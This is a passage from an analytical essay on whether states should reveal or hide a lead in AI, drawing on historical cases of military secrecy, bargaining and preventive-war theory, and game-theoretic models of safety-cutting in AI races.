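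The Air Force ranked security above performance, schedule and cost for the B-2, a larger stealth bomber, and secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15% to its price. An engineer still sold information about the B-2's radar to the Soviets. Members of Congress suspected the Pentagon of using secrecy to avoid scrutiny, and in 1986 the Air Force responded by publishing the total cost.

Secrecy can also prevent a state's own forces from learning to use a weapon. In the 1860s, France developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, so secretly that its army had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Green and Long describe a modern version of this problem in classified American war games, where players have to trust that secret weapons will work without knowing what they are.

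A state can also display an advantage it does not have. In the Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984, the United States tested an interceptor meant to destroy an incoming nuclear missile by hitting it. The organisers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would mistake a near miss for a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth test, the organisers removed the explosive but illuminated the target to make it easier to find, and the interceptor hit it.

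The Defense Department then abandoned the deception, partly because discovering it would have made the Soviets doubt American technology more generally. Mahnken quotes a Soviet ambassador's recollection that Moscow treated President Reagan's missile defence plans as a real threat. This suggests that the plans worried Soviet leaders, but it isn't evidence that the rigged test added to their worry.

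Mahnken's criteria for disclosure include Green and Long's question about countermeasures. He also asks how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy would react, how much a response would cost it, and how soon the revealing state could take the next step. A state with something better on the way risks less by showing what it has now. China seems to have become more willing to reveal its weapons as it grew stronger. It concealed new weapons for years to avoid provoking a response, then displayed an anti-ship ballistic missile and other systems at a parade in 2015.

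### Revealing an advantage in a crisis

Most of these disclosures were part of a long peacetime competition, where Green and Long think they are most useful. In a major war, a state would simply use what it had. In a crisis, it could demonstrate a secret weapon to make its rival back down, but as Long notes in International Security's podcast, the rival could repair its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. The demonstration would be more useful if the state could secure a lasting political gain before then. Mahnken is also sceptical of such demonstrations because he doubts that a new weapon would override the political reasons for a conflict.

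A 2024 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is more optimistic. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, built a mathematical model of two states bargaining in a crisis and found three situations in which revealing a secret capability makes sense:

- **To substitute for a show of force.** A state is much stronger than its rival realises, and reveals a new weapon instead of sending aircraft carriers.
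- **To reduce risk.** The two sides are about equally strong, but the rival's leaders are gambling, perhaps because they are in trouble at home. The disclosure makes them reconsider the odds.
- **To compensate for a poor performance.** A state has done badly in another war and displays new weapons to restore its reputation. The study expected Russia to do this because of its difficulties in Ukraine.

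The first two could work only if the rival's leaders noticed the disclosure, understood it and revised their estimates in time. Jensen and colleagues therefore think a state would need detailed intelligence on how those leaders judge military strength. The third has the further problem that a sensible rival will discount what it sees if weak states have the strongest motive to put on a display.

The CSIS study and Green and Long disagree less than they appear to. The study explains why a rival might step back from a crisis, while Green and Long ask whether the state that reveals an advantage would still have it in the next crisis. If the rival cannot counter the advantage for ten years, revealing it could help in both crises. If the advantage is a software flaw that the rival can repair in a week, revealing it might end the current crisis but would leave the state without it in the next.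 The study draws its conclusions from a model because states hide or exaggerate their strength too often for the record of how past crises ended to be reliable.

### What a rival infers from silence

A government that says nothing still affects what its rivals believe, because they will wonder why it is silent. In 1942, for example, Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin after noticing that physics journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. How much a rival can infer from silence depends partly on who else is speaking.

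Suppose a state's progress in AI is equally likely to be at level 1, 2 or 3. A rival cannot see the level, and will attack if the state is silent and its expected level is above 2.2. If the state would keep silent at every level, the rival expects the average, 2, and does not attack.

Now suppose that every state at level 1 proves how weak it is. The rival then knows that any silent state is at level 2 or 3. The average of these is 2.5, so the rival attacks. It would not attack a state it knew to be at level 2, so states at level 2 would do better to prove their level too. Only states at level 3 then remain silent, and the rival can infer their level from their silence.

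A few disclosures would not have this effect, because the average level of the silent states rises above 2.2 only when more than half of the states at level 1 have proved their weakness. While every state is silent, all are safe, so those at level 1 have no need to disclose. They might do so anyway to reassure voters or allies, or because they are unsure how nervous the rival is. If the rival would attack at any expected level above 1.8, silence would protect no state, and states at level 1 would have to prove their weakness to avoid an attack.

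A rival that attacks weak states may read silence as a sign of failure, whereas one that fears strong states may read it as a sign of a hidden breakthrough. Suppose a rival of the first kind attacks any state whose expected level is below 1.8. When the states at level 3 display their strength, the average level of the silent ones falls to 1.5, and they become targets.

The example assumes that a state can prove its level. With AI, proving that a model can do something is much easier than proving that no better model exists. A weak state may therefore be unable to prove that it is weak, even if it wants to.

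### Which parts of an AI lead could a state show?

Green and Long's two conditions give different answers for different AI advantages. The table applies them to three.

| Advantage | Could the leader replace it? | How could a rival respond? | What the leader should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret knowledge of flaws in a rival's software | Yes, if it can keep finding more | By repairing each flaw, often within days | Hide the stock, and reveal one flaw at most |
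| A better training method | Only by inventing another | By copying it, perhaps within months | Hide the method, and show results if necessary |
| A general lead in capability | It does not lose the lead by showing it | By catching up, with chips, skilled people and time | Show it, if the aim is to deter or bargain |

A single software flaw is the standard example of a fragile advantage, but a large stock of flaws is less fragile. A leader whose AI had found thousands of flaws could demonstrate one it could spare, and the rival would repair that flaw without learning where the others were. The demonstration would still put the others at risk, because the rival would search the rest of its software more carefully and, if many of the flaws were of the same type, might soon find them. The leader could not know in advance how many flaws it would lose.

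A rival that learns a training method can use it and has no need to defend against it, so Allison and Herzog's objection is strongest here. A written description or a single departing employee may be enough to pass the method on, and the leader cannot take it back. Showing only the results is safer, but a rival can still infer from them that a line of research is worth funding, as Stalin concluded after Hiroshima. If the leader shows results by selling access to a model, rivals may also distill the model.

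A general lead differs from a clandestine capability because it does not depend on a weakness that the rival can repair. A government that learns it is six months behind still needs six months of work, or a successful theft, to reach the leader's present position. The leader may have moved on by then, which is Mahnken's point about being ready to take the next step. But a six-month lead is much less imposing than the American lead in stealth was in 1985, when American intelligence expected Soviet air defences to remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least a decade.

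Fearon's problem of getting a rival to believe in an advantage is also easier to solve for a general lead in AI than it was for Japan's army. A rival could choose a hard technical problem and set a deadline, and the leader could solve it without explaining how it had trained the model. The rival could then check the answer. This would prove the leader's ability while revealing little else, but it wouldn't prove that the leader could turn that ability into military power.

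Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a strategy of this kind in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the race to superintelligence. He wanted American companies to guard their model weights and, even more urgently, their training methods, because he thought China could otherwise steal most of the lead. The United States and its allies would then get well ahead. Once China could see that it was going to lose, Washington would offer a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in its affairs.

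The strategy would conceal the advances that China could copy quickly and reveal the rest. It would also offer China a promise of restraint. Spies could not obtain such a promise, whereas they could obtain the information that Truman and Stimson hoped to trade to Stalin.

But the offer would come when the United States was about to become strong enough to break its promise. If the demonstration was too weak, China would have no reason to concede. If it was strong enough to convince Chinese leaders that they were losing, it would also show them what could happen if they trusted Washington and were wrong. Fearon treats this inability to make binding promises as a separate cause of war that can operate even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies his theory to superintelligence, describes it as a greater danger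 than hidden information.

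## Would a rival attack a leader it could see pulling ahead?

Aschenbrenner's plan relies on China giving up once it sees it is losing. China might attack instead, even if it understood the situation perfectly.

### War between well-informed states

Britain's behavior in the 1930s suggests that wars don't come only from mistakes about strength. If they did, two governments that knew all the facts would always settle. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a state that knew exactly what would satisfy its opponent would then always hand it over, however much it was, because fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Britain instead made growing concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and stopped once it was fairly sure. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in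 the east, he could see no way of accommodating him.

Powell instead attributes war to states' inability to make binding promises, which Fearon had also treated as a cause. A state that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

Suppose the two states dividing $100 in the earlier example will have another $100 to divide next year. A war in either year costs each side $20, and a war this year gives the winner both sums. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance next year. If it fights now, it expects 70% of $200, minus $20, which is $120. If it waits, the rising state can safely offer it nothing next year, because a war would then cost the declining state $20 and win it only $10 on average. Even if the rising state gave it all of this year's $100, the declining state would be $20 worse off than if it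 had fought.

Both states could do better than this, because they would have $200 between them in peace and only $160 after a war. The rising state expects only $40 from a war this year, so it would be willing to give up $100 now and $30 next year, keeping $70 for itself. But next year it would have no reason to hand over the $30. Its rival knows this and attacks, even though neither side is mistaken about anything.

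Whether peace is possible depends on the size and speed of the shift. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, it could expect $30 from a war next year, so the rising state would have to offer it at least that much. The declining state could then get up to $130 by staying at peace. In this example, peace becomes impossible only if the declining state's chance of winning falls below 40%. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power also explain attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first, and wars over territory that would make its owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights.

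A lead in AI that grew slowly would leave more room for states to bargain. The more dangerous case is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with little or no human involvement and each generation builds the next. The balance of power might then shift within months, before the leader found a way to bind itself to a bargain.

A state might also attack because keeping up is too expensive. Powell notes that the cost of maintaining enough forces to deter a rival forever can exceed the expected cost of one attempt to remove the threat. A country facing decades of trying to match a richer rival's spending on AI might make the same calculation.

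In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state does not avert an attack by limiting its own future power. States have abandoned weapons programmes and created demilitarised zones to do this. The leader in AI could offer to slow down, but its rival would need to be able to check that it had, and the leader would have to be unable to speed up again quickly. Even if the leader deleted a model's weights in front of witnesses, its researchers would still know how to train another.

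### When the rival cannot be sure

In Powell's account, the shift in power happens whether or not anyone wants it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a government chooses to make. If its rival can see these investments perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters the government from making them, and the peace holds. If the rival might miss them, the government may be tempted to build up in secret and reveal the result when it is too late to stop. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence, as the United States and its allies did in 2003 when they invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

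Debs and Monteiro's argument favours openness only if the leader can and will hold back when threatened. A government that controlled its country's frontier AI could avoid any development its rival had threatened to attack. But if the United States could not restrain its AI companies, or did not want to, visible progress would let China foresee a shift in power that its threats could not prevent. Powell expects war in that situation. The MAIM proposal also assumes that a threatened leader can and will hold back.

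### A condition for an attack

A simple condition can bring these arguments together. The rival attacks if

p × q × L > C

where p is the probability, in the rival's view, that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it against the rival. The chance that an attack would prevent this is q, the loss the rival would suffer if nothing stopped the leader is L, and the cost of attacking, including any retaliation, is C.

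If L is 100, q is 0.5 and C is 20, the rival attacks when p is above 0.4. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| What the leader does | p | q | p × q × L | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses its progress and does nothing else | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | Yes |
| Hides its progress, and the rival finds out | 0.7 | 0.5 | 35 | Yes |
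| Hides its progress, and the rival does not find out | Below 0.4 | 0.5 | Below 20 | No |
| Discloses its progress and reassures the rival | 0.35 | 0.5 | 17.5 | No |
| Discloses its progress and hardens its sites | 0.6 | 0.25 | 15 | No |

If the rival has a 0.3 chance of discovering a hidden project, hiding it leads to an attack with probability 0.3. The rival's belief, p, is higher after a discovery than after open disclosure because the rival will wonder why the leader hid the project. Hardening the project's sites halves q, which raises the threshold for p to 0.8. A leader that hid its project and hardened its sites would be safe from attack even if the rival discovered the project.

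In the table, reassurance prevents an attack, but in practice it may fail. If it does, the leader has revealed its progress to a rival that still feels threatened. With these numbers, disclosure with reassurance is safer than hiding only if the reassurance has more than a 70% chance of working.

The rival might also attack after looking for a secret project and finding nothing. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader has a project that would give it a decisive advantage, and expects the leader to use that advantage. If the rival's spies had a 20% chance of finding such a project if one existed, then finding nothing lowers the rival's estimate only to 44%, and it still attacks. If they had a 60% chance, the estimate falls to 29% and the rival holds back. A leader without such a project is therefore safer if it is easy to spy on.

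The condition leaves out time. A rival that waits may get better evidence, but it may also lose its chance to stop the project. If q had fallen to 0.2 by the time a hidden project was discovered, the rival would not attack even if p were 0.7. Secrecy could therefore protect a leader that was close to finishing. But a rival that expected this would have a reason to attack early, while its evidence was still weak.

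### Could AI defeat a nuclear-armed state?

James Fearon, whose 1995 article explained how hidden strength can cause wars, thinks nuclear powers have little reason to fear that AI will leave them defenceless. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A state that can destroy some of its enemy's cities is dangerous to invade, however weak it is otherwise. North Korea's population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To escape this danger, a state with AGI would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear forces in a single strike or build an almost perfect defence against them.

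To disarm a rival, a state would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, and all of them had to work, it would succeed only 37% of the time. In practice, an attack could tolerate some failures, but Fearon argues that even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the odds.

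The defender could also make the attack harder. It could build decoys, choose its moves at random, or cut its command systems off from outside networks. The United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy ships. A country facing a perfect missile defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

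If Fearon is right, a preventive attack would be a terrible mistake, because the leader is much less likely to gain a decisive advantage than the rival fears, and the rival would lose much less if that happened. But he accepts that a partial improvement in one side's ability to strike first could start a new arms race, and that in a severe crisis each side might fear the other was about to strike.

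Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that anyone can set such limits in advance. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon replies that analysts cannot usefully discuss policy if they may imagine any ability at all.

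His argument is most convincing for a lead like the present one. If an AI designed a better way to track submarines, the leading state would still need sensors, ships and years of production, and its rival could use the time to build decoys. The argument is less convincing if AI soon speeds up manufacturing as well as research.

### What governments believe

A government decides whether to attack based on what it believes, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, makes this point in another chapter of the collection. He thinks the risk of war depends less on how fast a country is approaching AGI, or what AGI would actually do for it, than on what other countries' leaders expect. So even if Fearon is right, Chinese leaders might attack because they disagree with him.

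Disbelief in superintelligence may be making war less likely for now. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. This would change if a rival's best AI systems were visibly undergoing intelligence recursion. A government might then accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

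A leader is protected while its rivals doubt that AI will decide which country dominates, but politicians increasingly talk as if it will. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A convincing demonstration of superhuman military planning could do much more than a slogan to end a rival's doubts.

Mueller therefore advises a leading state with a nervous rival not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the American government has limited influence over what people think about AGI. Companies and individuals seeking investment have more influence, and they have strong reasons to talk up the technology.

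In her chapter, Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself, because states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She thinks a faster, more transparent race could be safer. It is most likely to be safer if rivals overestimate the leader's progress.

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) does not defend these assumptions, but argues that if both are true, China has the same reason to stop an American superintelligence project that the United States has to start one. The project would then carry a serious risk of war unless China did not understand its importance, did not know about it, or thought it could win the race itself.

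They think the project would probably be too large to keep secret. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, adds that rivals could monitor energy use and the movements of well-known researchers.

The third exception is the most relevant to a lead of about six months. A rival that close can still hope to win, so it has less reason to attack. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the much larger lead that Aschenbrenner wanted is the most dangerous kind to reveal.

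### What an attack would cost

An attack on the United States could lead to a nuclear war that destroyed the attacker, and this risk raises C. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might still find a smaller attack worthwhile, such as a cyberattack, a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, or even a small nuclear strike. The rival might bet on a limited response because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war. It would have to act before the leader had superintelligence, since by assumption it could do nothing afterwards.

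Iran has shown that a state will bomb private data centres during a war. In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, the Revolutionary Guard sent drones against Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, causing fires, structural damage and power cuts. According to The Intercept (2026), this was the first deliberate military attack on privately owned data centres. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already started, and it hit sites that provided ordinary cloud services. The attack shows that fairly cheap weapons can damage data centres, but it gives little evidence about whether a state would start a war to stop a training run.

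Mueller describes three approaches to discouraging a preventive attack. They correspond roughly to lowering q, raising C and lowering p.

**Denial** makes an attack less likely to succeed. A leader can shoot down incoming missiles, strengthen buildings and software, keep spare capacity elsewhere, or hide its facilities and set up false targets. It can hide facilities without hiding how good its models are. For example, it could publish test scores without revealing which building holds the weights.

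Denial requires spending in advance, and an attacker can target whatever the leader has left unprotected. Private companies may also resist spending on defences that slow them down. Even a small chance of success may justify an attack that costs little enough. With L at 100, an attack that costs 1 and has a 5% chance of working makes sense whenever p is above 0.2.

The threat of punishment can deter an attack by making the consequences worse for the attacker. The United States already has powerful armed forces, so it can threaten retaliation without building much new. Threatening only the rival's AI projects might not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own project to stop the leader's. A threat to answer a minor attack with nuclear weapons would be hard to believe. An attacker that expected to stay anonymous might not fear retaliation at all,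 so Mueller recommends getting better at identifying who is responsible for covert attacks.

Reassurance makes peace more attractive to the rival. Mueller's examples include joint research, openness about the leader's aims, and deliberately leaving some AI facilities vulnerable. He doubts that China would trust American reassurance now, because reputations change slowly and governments usually believe actions over words.

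A leader can combine the approaches but cannot fully pursue all of them at once. Strong defences reduce the vulnerability that might have reassured the rival. Openness about a project may reduce suspicion but also makes the project easier to attack. The best measures help in one way without hurting in another. For example, spare computing capacity makes an attack less useful without threatening anyone.

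### Why China might prefer to follow

An attack would also cut off China's access to American research. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies find out what works and then putting it to better use. Chinese leaders who took this view would invest in espionage and regard an attack as counterproductive. They might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI that a private company had built.

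Chinese policy offers some support for this idea. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve AGI, but want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. A country with that aim loses less if someone else builds AGI first. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a more mixed picture, in which AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides Silicon Valley.

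Following the leader is attractive to China only if it expects to catch up. A leader that stopped every leak might lengthen its lead, but China would then have less to lose by attacking. The leader could reduce the risk of attack by sharing some of the benefits of its AI, as Aschenbrenner proposed. China would also have to believe that the leader would not use a temporary advantage to become permanently dominant. If intelligence recursion turned a six-month lead into an unbeatable one, following would no longer be safe.

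### The leader might attack first

The state that is ahead might also start the war. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identify variables that affect the risk of preventive war and apply them to AGI in three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely overall, but they think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting it.

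The attack condition suggests some reasons why. Before AGI exists, a worried follower has to risk war on the basis of a forecast. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have used it to improve its weapons and defences, so starting a war might harm it less. But it also has less to lose by waiting, because a rival that caught up would not necessarily be able to destroy it.

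If Burdette and Demelash are right, the follower has its own reason to hide its progress. A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes recommends that the American government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes includes military strikes on Chinese data centres among the options, even before China has AGI. He also wants intelligence agencies to start working out what evidence would justify such a step. If China got AGI first, he would have the United States prepare to steal or copy it.

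CNAS recommends planning for an attack but does not recommend attacking. It also calls for talks with China about AGI and for better ways to track the resources and model abilities that might lead to it. It warns that AGI may arrive gradually and be hard to observe clearly, so there might be no obvious moment to act. CNAS does not expect AGI to bring dominance automatically, since a state would still have to turn its technical ability into wealth and power.

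Discussing strikes in public could affect what China reveals. If Chinese leaders believe that visible progress could get their data centres bombed, they may slow down, as Debs and Monteiro would expect if the United States could see everything. But if they think they can escape notice, they have a reason to move the work somewhere secret. American officials would then have weaker evidence when deciding whether to attack.

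The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In July 1963, President Kennedy had Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. The following year, a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of attacking. It also warned that the United States could not be confident it had found all the important sites, so even a successful strike might not prevent a test.

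In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China, which tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium. In terms of the attack condition, officials thought L was modest, q uncertain and C high. China's secrecy had helped to protect it by making a successful strike less likely, even though the Americans knew a test was coming.

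A strike on Chinese AI would be much more dangerous than a strike on China's nuclear program would have been in 1964, because China can now retaliate against American cities, which it could not do then. American officials would have to fear Chinese AI far more than their predecessors feared a Chinese bomb before they thought an attack was worth the risk.

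## Does knowing who is ahead make rivals race harder?

A rival that decides against an attack still has to choose how fast to develop its own AI and how many precautions to take. Testing a model thoroughly and fixing the problems found takes time, so a developer that fears losing may skip some of this work. Learning who is ahead could make a follower skip more of it if the follower sees that it might still win, or less if it sees that it has no chance.

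### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

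Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper works out what the teams would do in equilibrium, when none could gain by changing its own choice alone. It compares three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows everyone's.

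When all capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose two bitter enemies (e = 1) have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.0, and the follower could beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The follower would then have almost a 20% chance of success instead of none. To prevent this, the leader must lower its safety to 0.3, the size of the gap, so that the follower could not win even by taking no precautions. The leader therefore wins with a 70% chance of disaster. If the follower's capability were 0.5 or less, the leader could be completely safe.

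When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk because they expect to be behind. With two enemies and µ = 2, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The leader in the example would choose a safety level of 0.75, which cuts the risk of disaster from 70% to 25%. But secrecy is more dangerous when the leader is weak and the follower is much weaker. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the leader would choose 0.4 in a secret race and 0.7 in a public one.

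The paper's formulas average over all the capabilities that two teams might have. They give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest situation in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to it in 2013, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A leader deciding what to disclose today can affect only which of the last two columns applies. Publicity makes the race more dangerous in the first and third rows, makes no difference in the second, and makes it safer in the fourth. The paper's summary, that more information means more danger, is therefore too strong for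 this choice. Publicity can reduce the danger when enmity is fairly low and cutting corners matters a lot compared with capability.

The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams and the settings of the first row, the risk is about 67% whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities. American companies are racing one another as well as China, and they can see each other's published test scores. Even if Washington could hide the national lead from Beijing, American companies would still have reason to hurry because of this domestic competition.

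### When the better team can lose

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up for two states but add luck. If d is one state's lead in performance (capability minus safety), its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

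The effect of knowing who is ahead depends on how much luck matters. If a little extra speed almost guarantees victory, two states that know they are level have a strong reason to cut corners. When luck matters more, extra speed improves their chances less, and both quickly become more careful. In a secret race, the importance of luck has less effect on how states behave, and much of the danger comes from weak states that take risks because they believe they are behind.

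In the main simulation, µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Publicity is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. Publicity can therefore be safer even in a race where a large lead nearly always wins. With the same settings but no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49% under either publicity or secrecy.

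Both papers find that hostility makes a race more dangerous, and that states would be safest if they did not know even their own capabilities. Both also find that publicity can do harm when a race between enemies is close and a small lead decides it. In the earlier model, publicity never helps when enmity is at its maximum, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it can help even bitter enemies if the outcome of the race is uncertain enough.

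On one view, races are likely to become more decisive as the technology matures, so a state should be open about its capabilities early in a race and more secretive near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb.

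It is hard to say which stage AI has reached. Progress that comes from buying more chips is fairly predictable, which suggests a decisive race, but a new training method can still change who is ahead. What governments believe also matters, because a state that wrongly thinks a small lead will decide the race will cut corners needlessly. Emery-Xu and colleagues gave excitement about language models as an example of hype that might have this effect, since experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. That example now looks weak, but the general warning still holds.

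In an extension of the model, the loser's precautions also affect the risk, as they would if both countries released powerful systems before either had won. The risk is higher in this version because the loser is usually less careful than the winner and each state bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness.

### Followers with nothing to lose

In both models, a follower that sees it is far behind has little reason to take risks, though this depends on how it feels about losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable, the follower will hold back a dangerous technology until it catches up. But when hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the same research.

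Armstrong and colleagues excluded teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, which would mean an enmity above 1. A government that expected a rival with superintelligence to destroy it might come close to that preference. Showing it that it was far behind could make it less careful.

### Khrushchev's missiles

The Soviet Union tried to discourage the United States by appearing to be far ahead. In October 1957 it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket developed as an intercontinental missile. Khrushchev also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would give in to Soviet demands because they believed they could not catch up.

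Sputnik demonstrated real Soviet progress, and it made the United States hurry. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, partly because his government underestimated Soviet progress. He gave it priority after the launch, and the first American satellite reached orbit less than four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard this as an example of two rivals racing harder once they learn that they are close.

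The Soviet boasts about missile production had no such proof. Sputnik showed that the Soviets could build a rocket of that size, but not how many they had built. The US Air Force expected them to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they were ahead, with 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

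Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the build-up as the behaviour of a state that believes it is behind but cannot see its rival clearly. They suggest that the Soviets might have prevented it by sharing credible information about their forces. But the Soviets were weak, and Khrushchev wanted to hide it. Disclosure might have calmed the Americans, but he would have lost the advantage he was seeking.

Almost all the missiles arrived after the Americans knew they were ahead, which is a problem for their explanation. Orders placed during the scare probably account for some of them, and Washington may also have decided it liked having a large lead. In either case, learning the truth did not stop the race. The episode is good evidence that an unproven boast can make a rival work harder, but weaker evidence that accurate information would make it relax. It also concerns how many weapons a state builds,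 whereas the models hold a state's resources fixed and deal with how careful it is.

Their example of successful secrecy is South Africa, which assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without provoking a race. The case fits the theory less well than it seems to, because neither superpower needed to race South Africa.

### Which kinds of openness narrow a race

Disclosure can change what rivals are able to do, as well as what they believe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, discussed this in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He separates openness about science, computer code and data from openness about capabilities, safety techniques and goals.

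Publishing science and code brings competitors closer together. If everyone has the same methods, the remaining differences come mainly from computing power and data, and more developers can work near the frontier. A close race makes it harder for the leader to pause. Bostrom imagines a safety measure that needs six months of work after the rest of the AI is ready. A developer with a shorter lead would have to give up first place to do that work. The United States leads by about six months, so it would have just enough time for that work, but only if it kept its methods secret.

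The leader might also have to accept a safer system that performs worse, such as one that runs a hundred times slower. It could accept this for a while if its lead were large, but hardly at all in a close race.

Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It gives governments and the public time to prepare, and helps a government that wants control of the leading project see when to step in. But it may also intensify competition, as in the models. He is much more positive about openness on safety techniques, provided they do not reveal too much about how to build the AI. Outsiders can find dangers that a developer has convinced itself it can ignore. He also favours openness about goals, because competitors have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins.

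Results published long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread anyway, so a developer could be open at first and close up later. But rivals would know it could close up, so they would have less reason to trust its openness as a promise to share.

A leader could therefore reduce the conflict between caution and openness by telling rivals how it tests for dangerous behaviour and what it intends to do with its systems, while keeping secret the methods that make those systems powerful.

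### Watching the pace instead of the lead

A rival may care less about who is ahead than about whether the other side is rushing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Accelerating makes a country more likely to reach AGI first, but it also puts both countries in greater danger.

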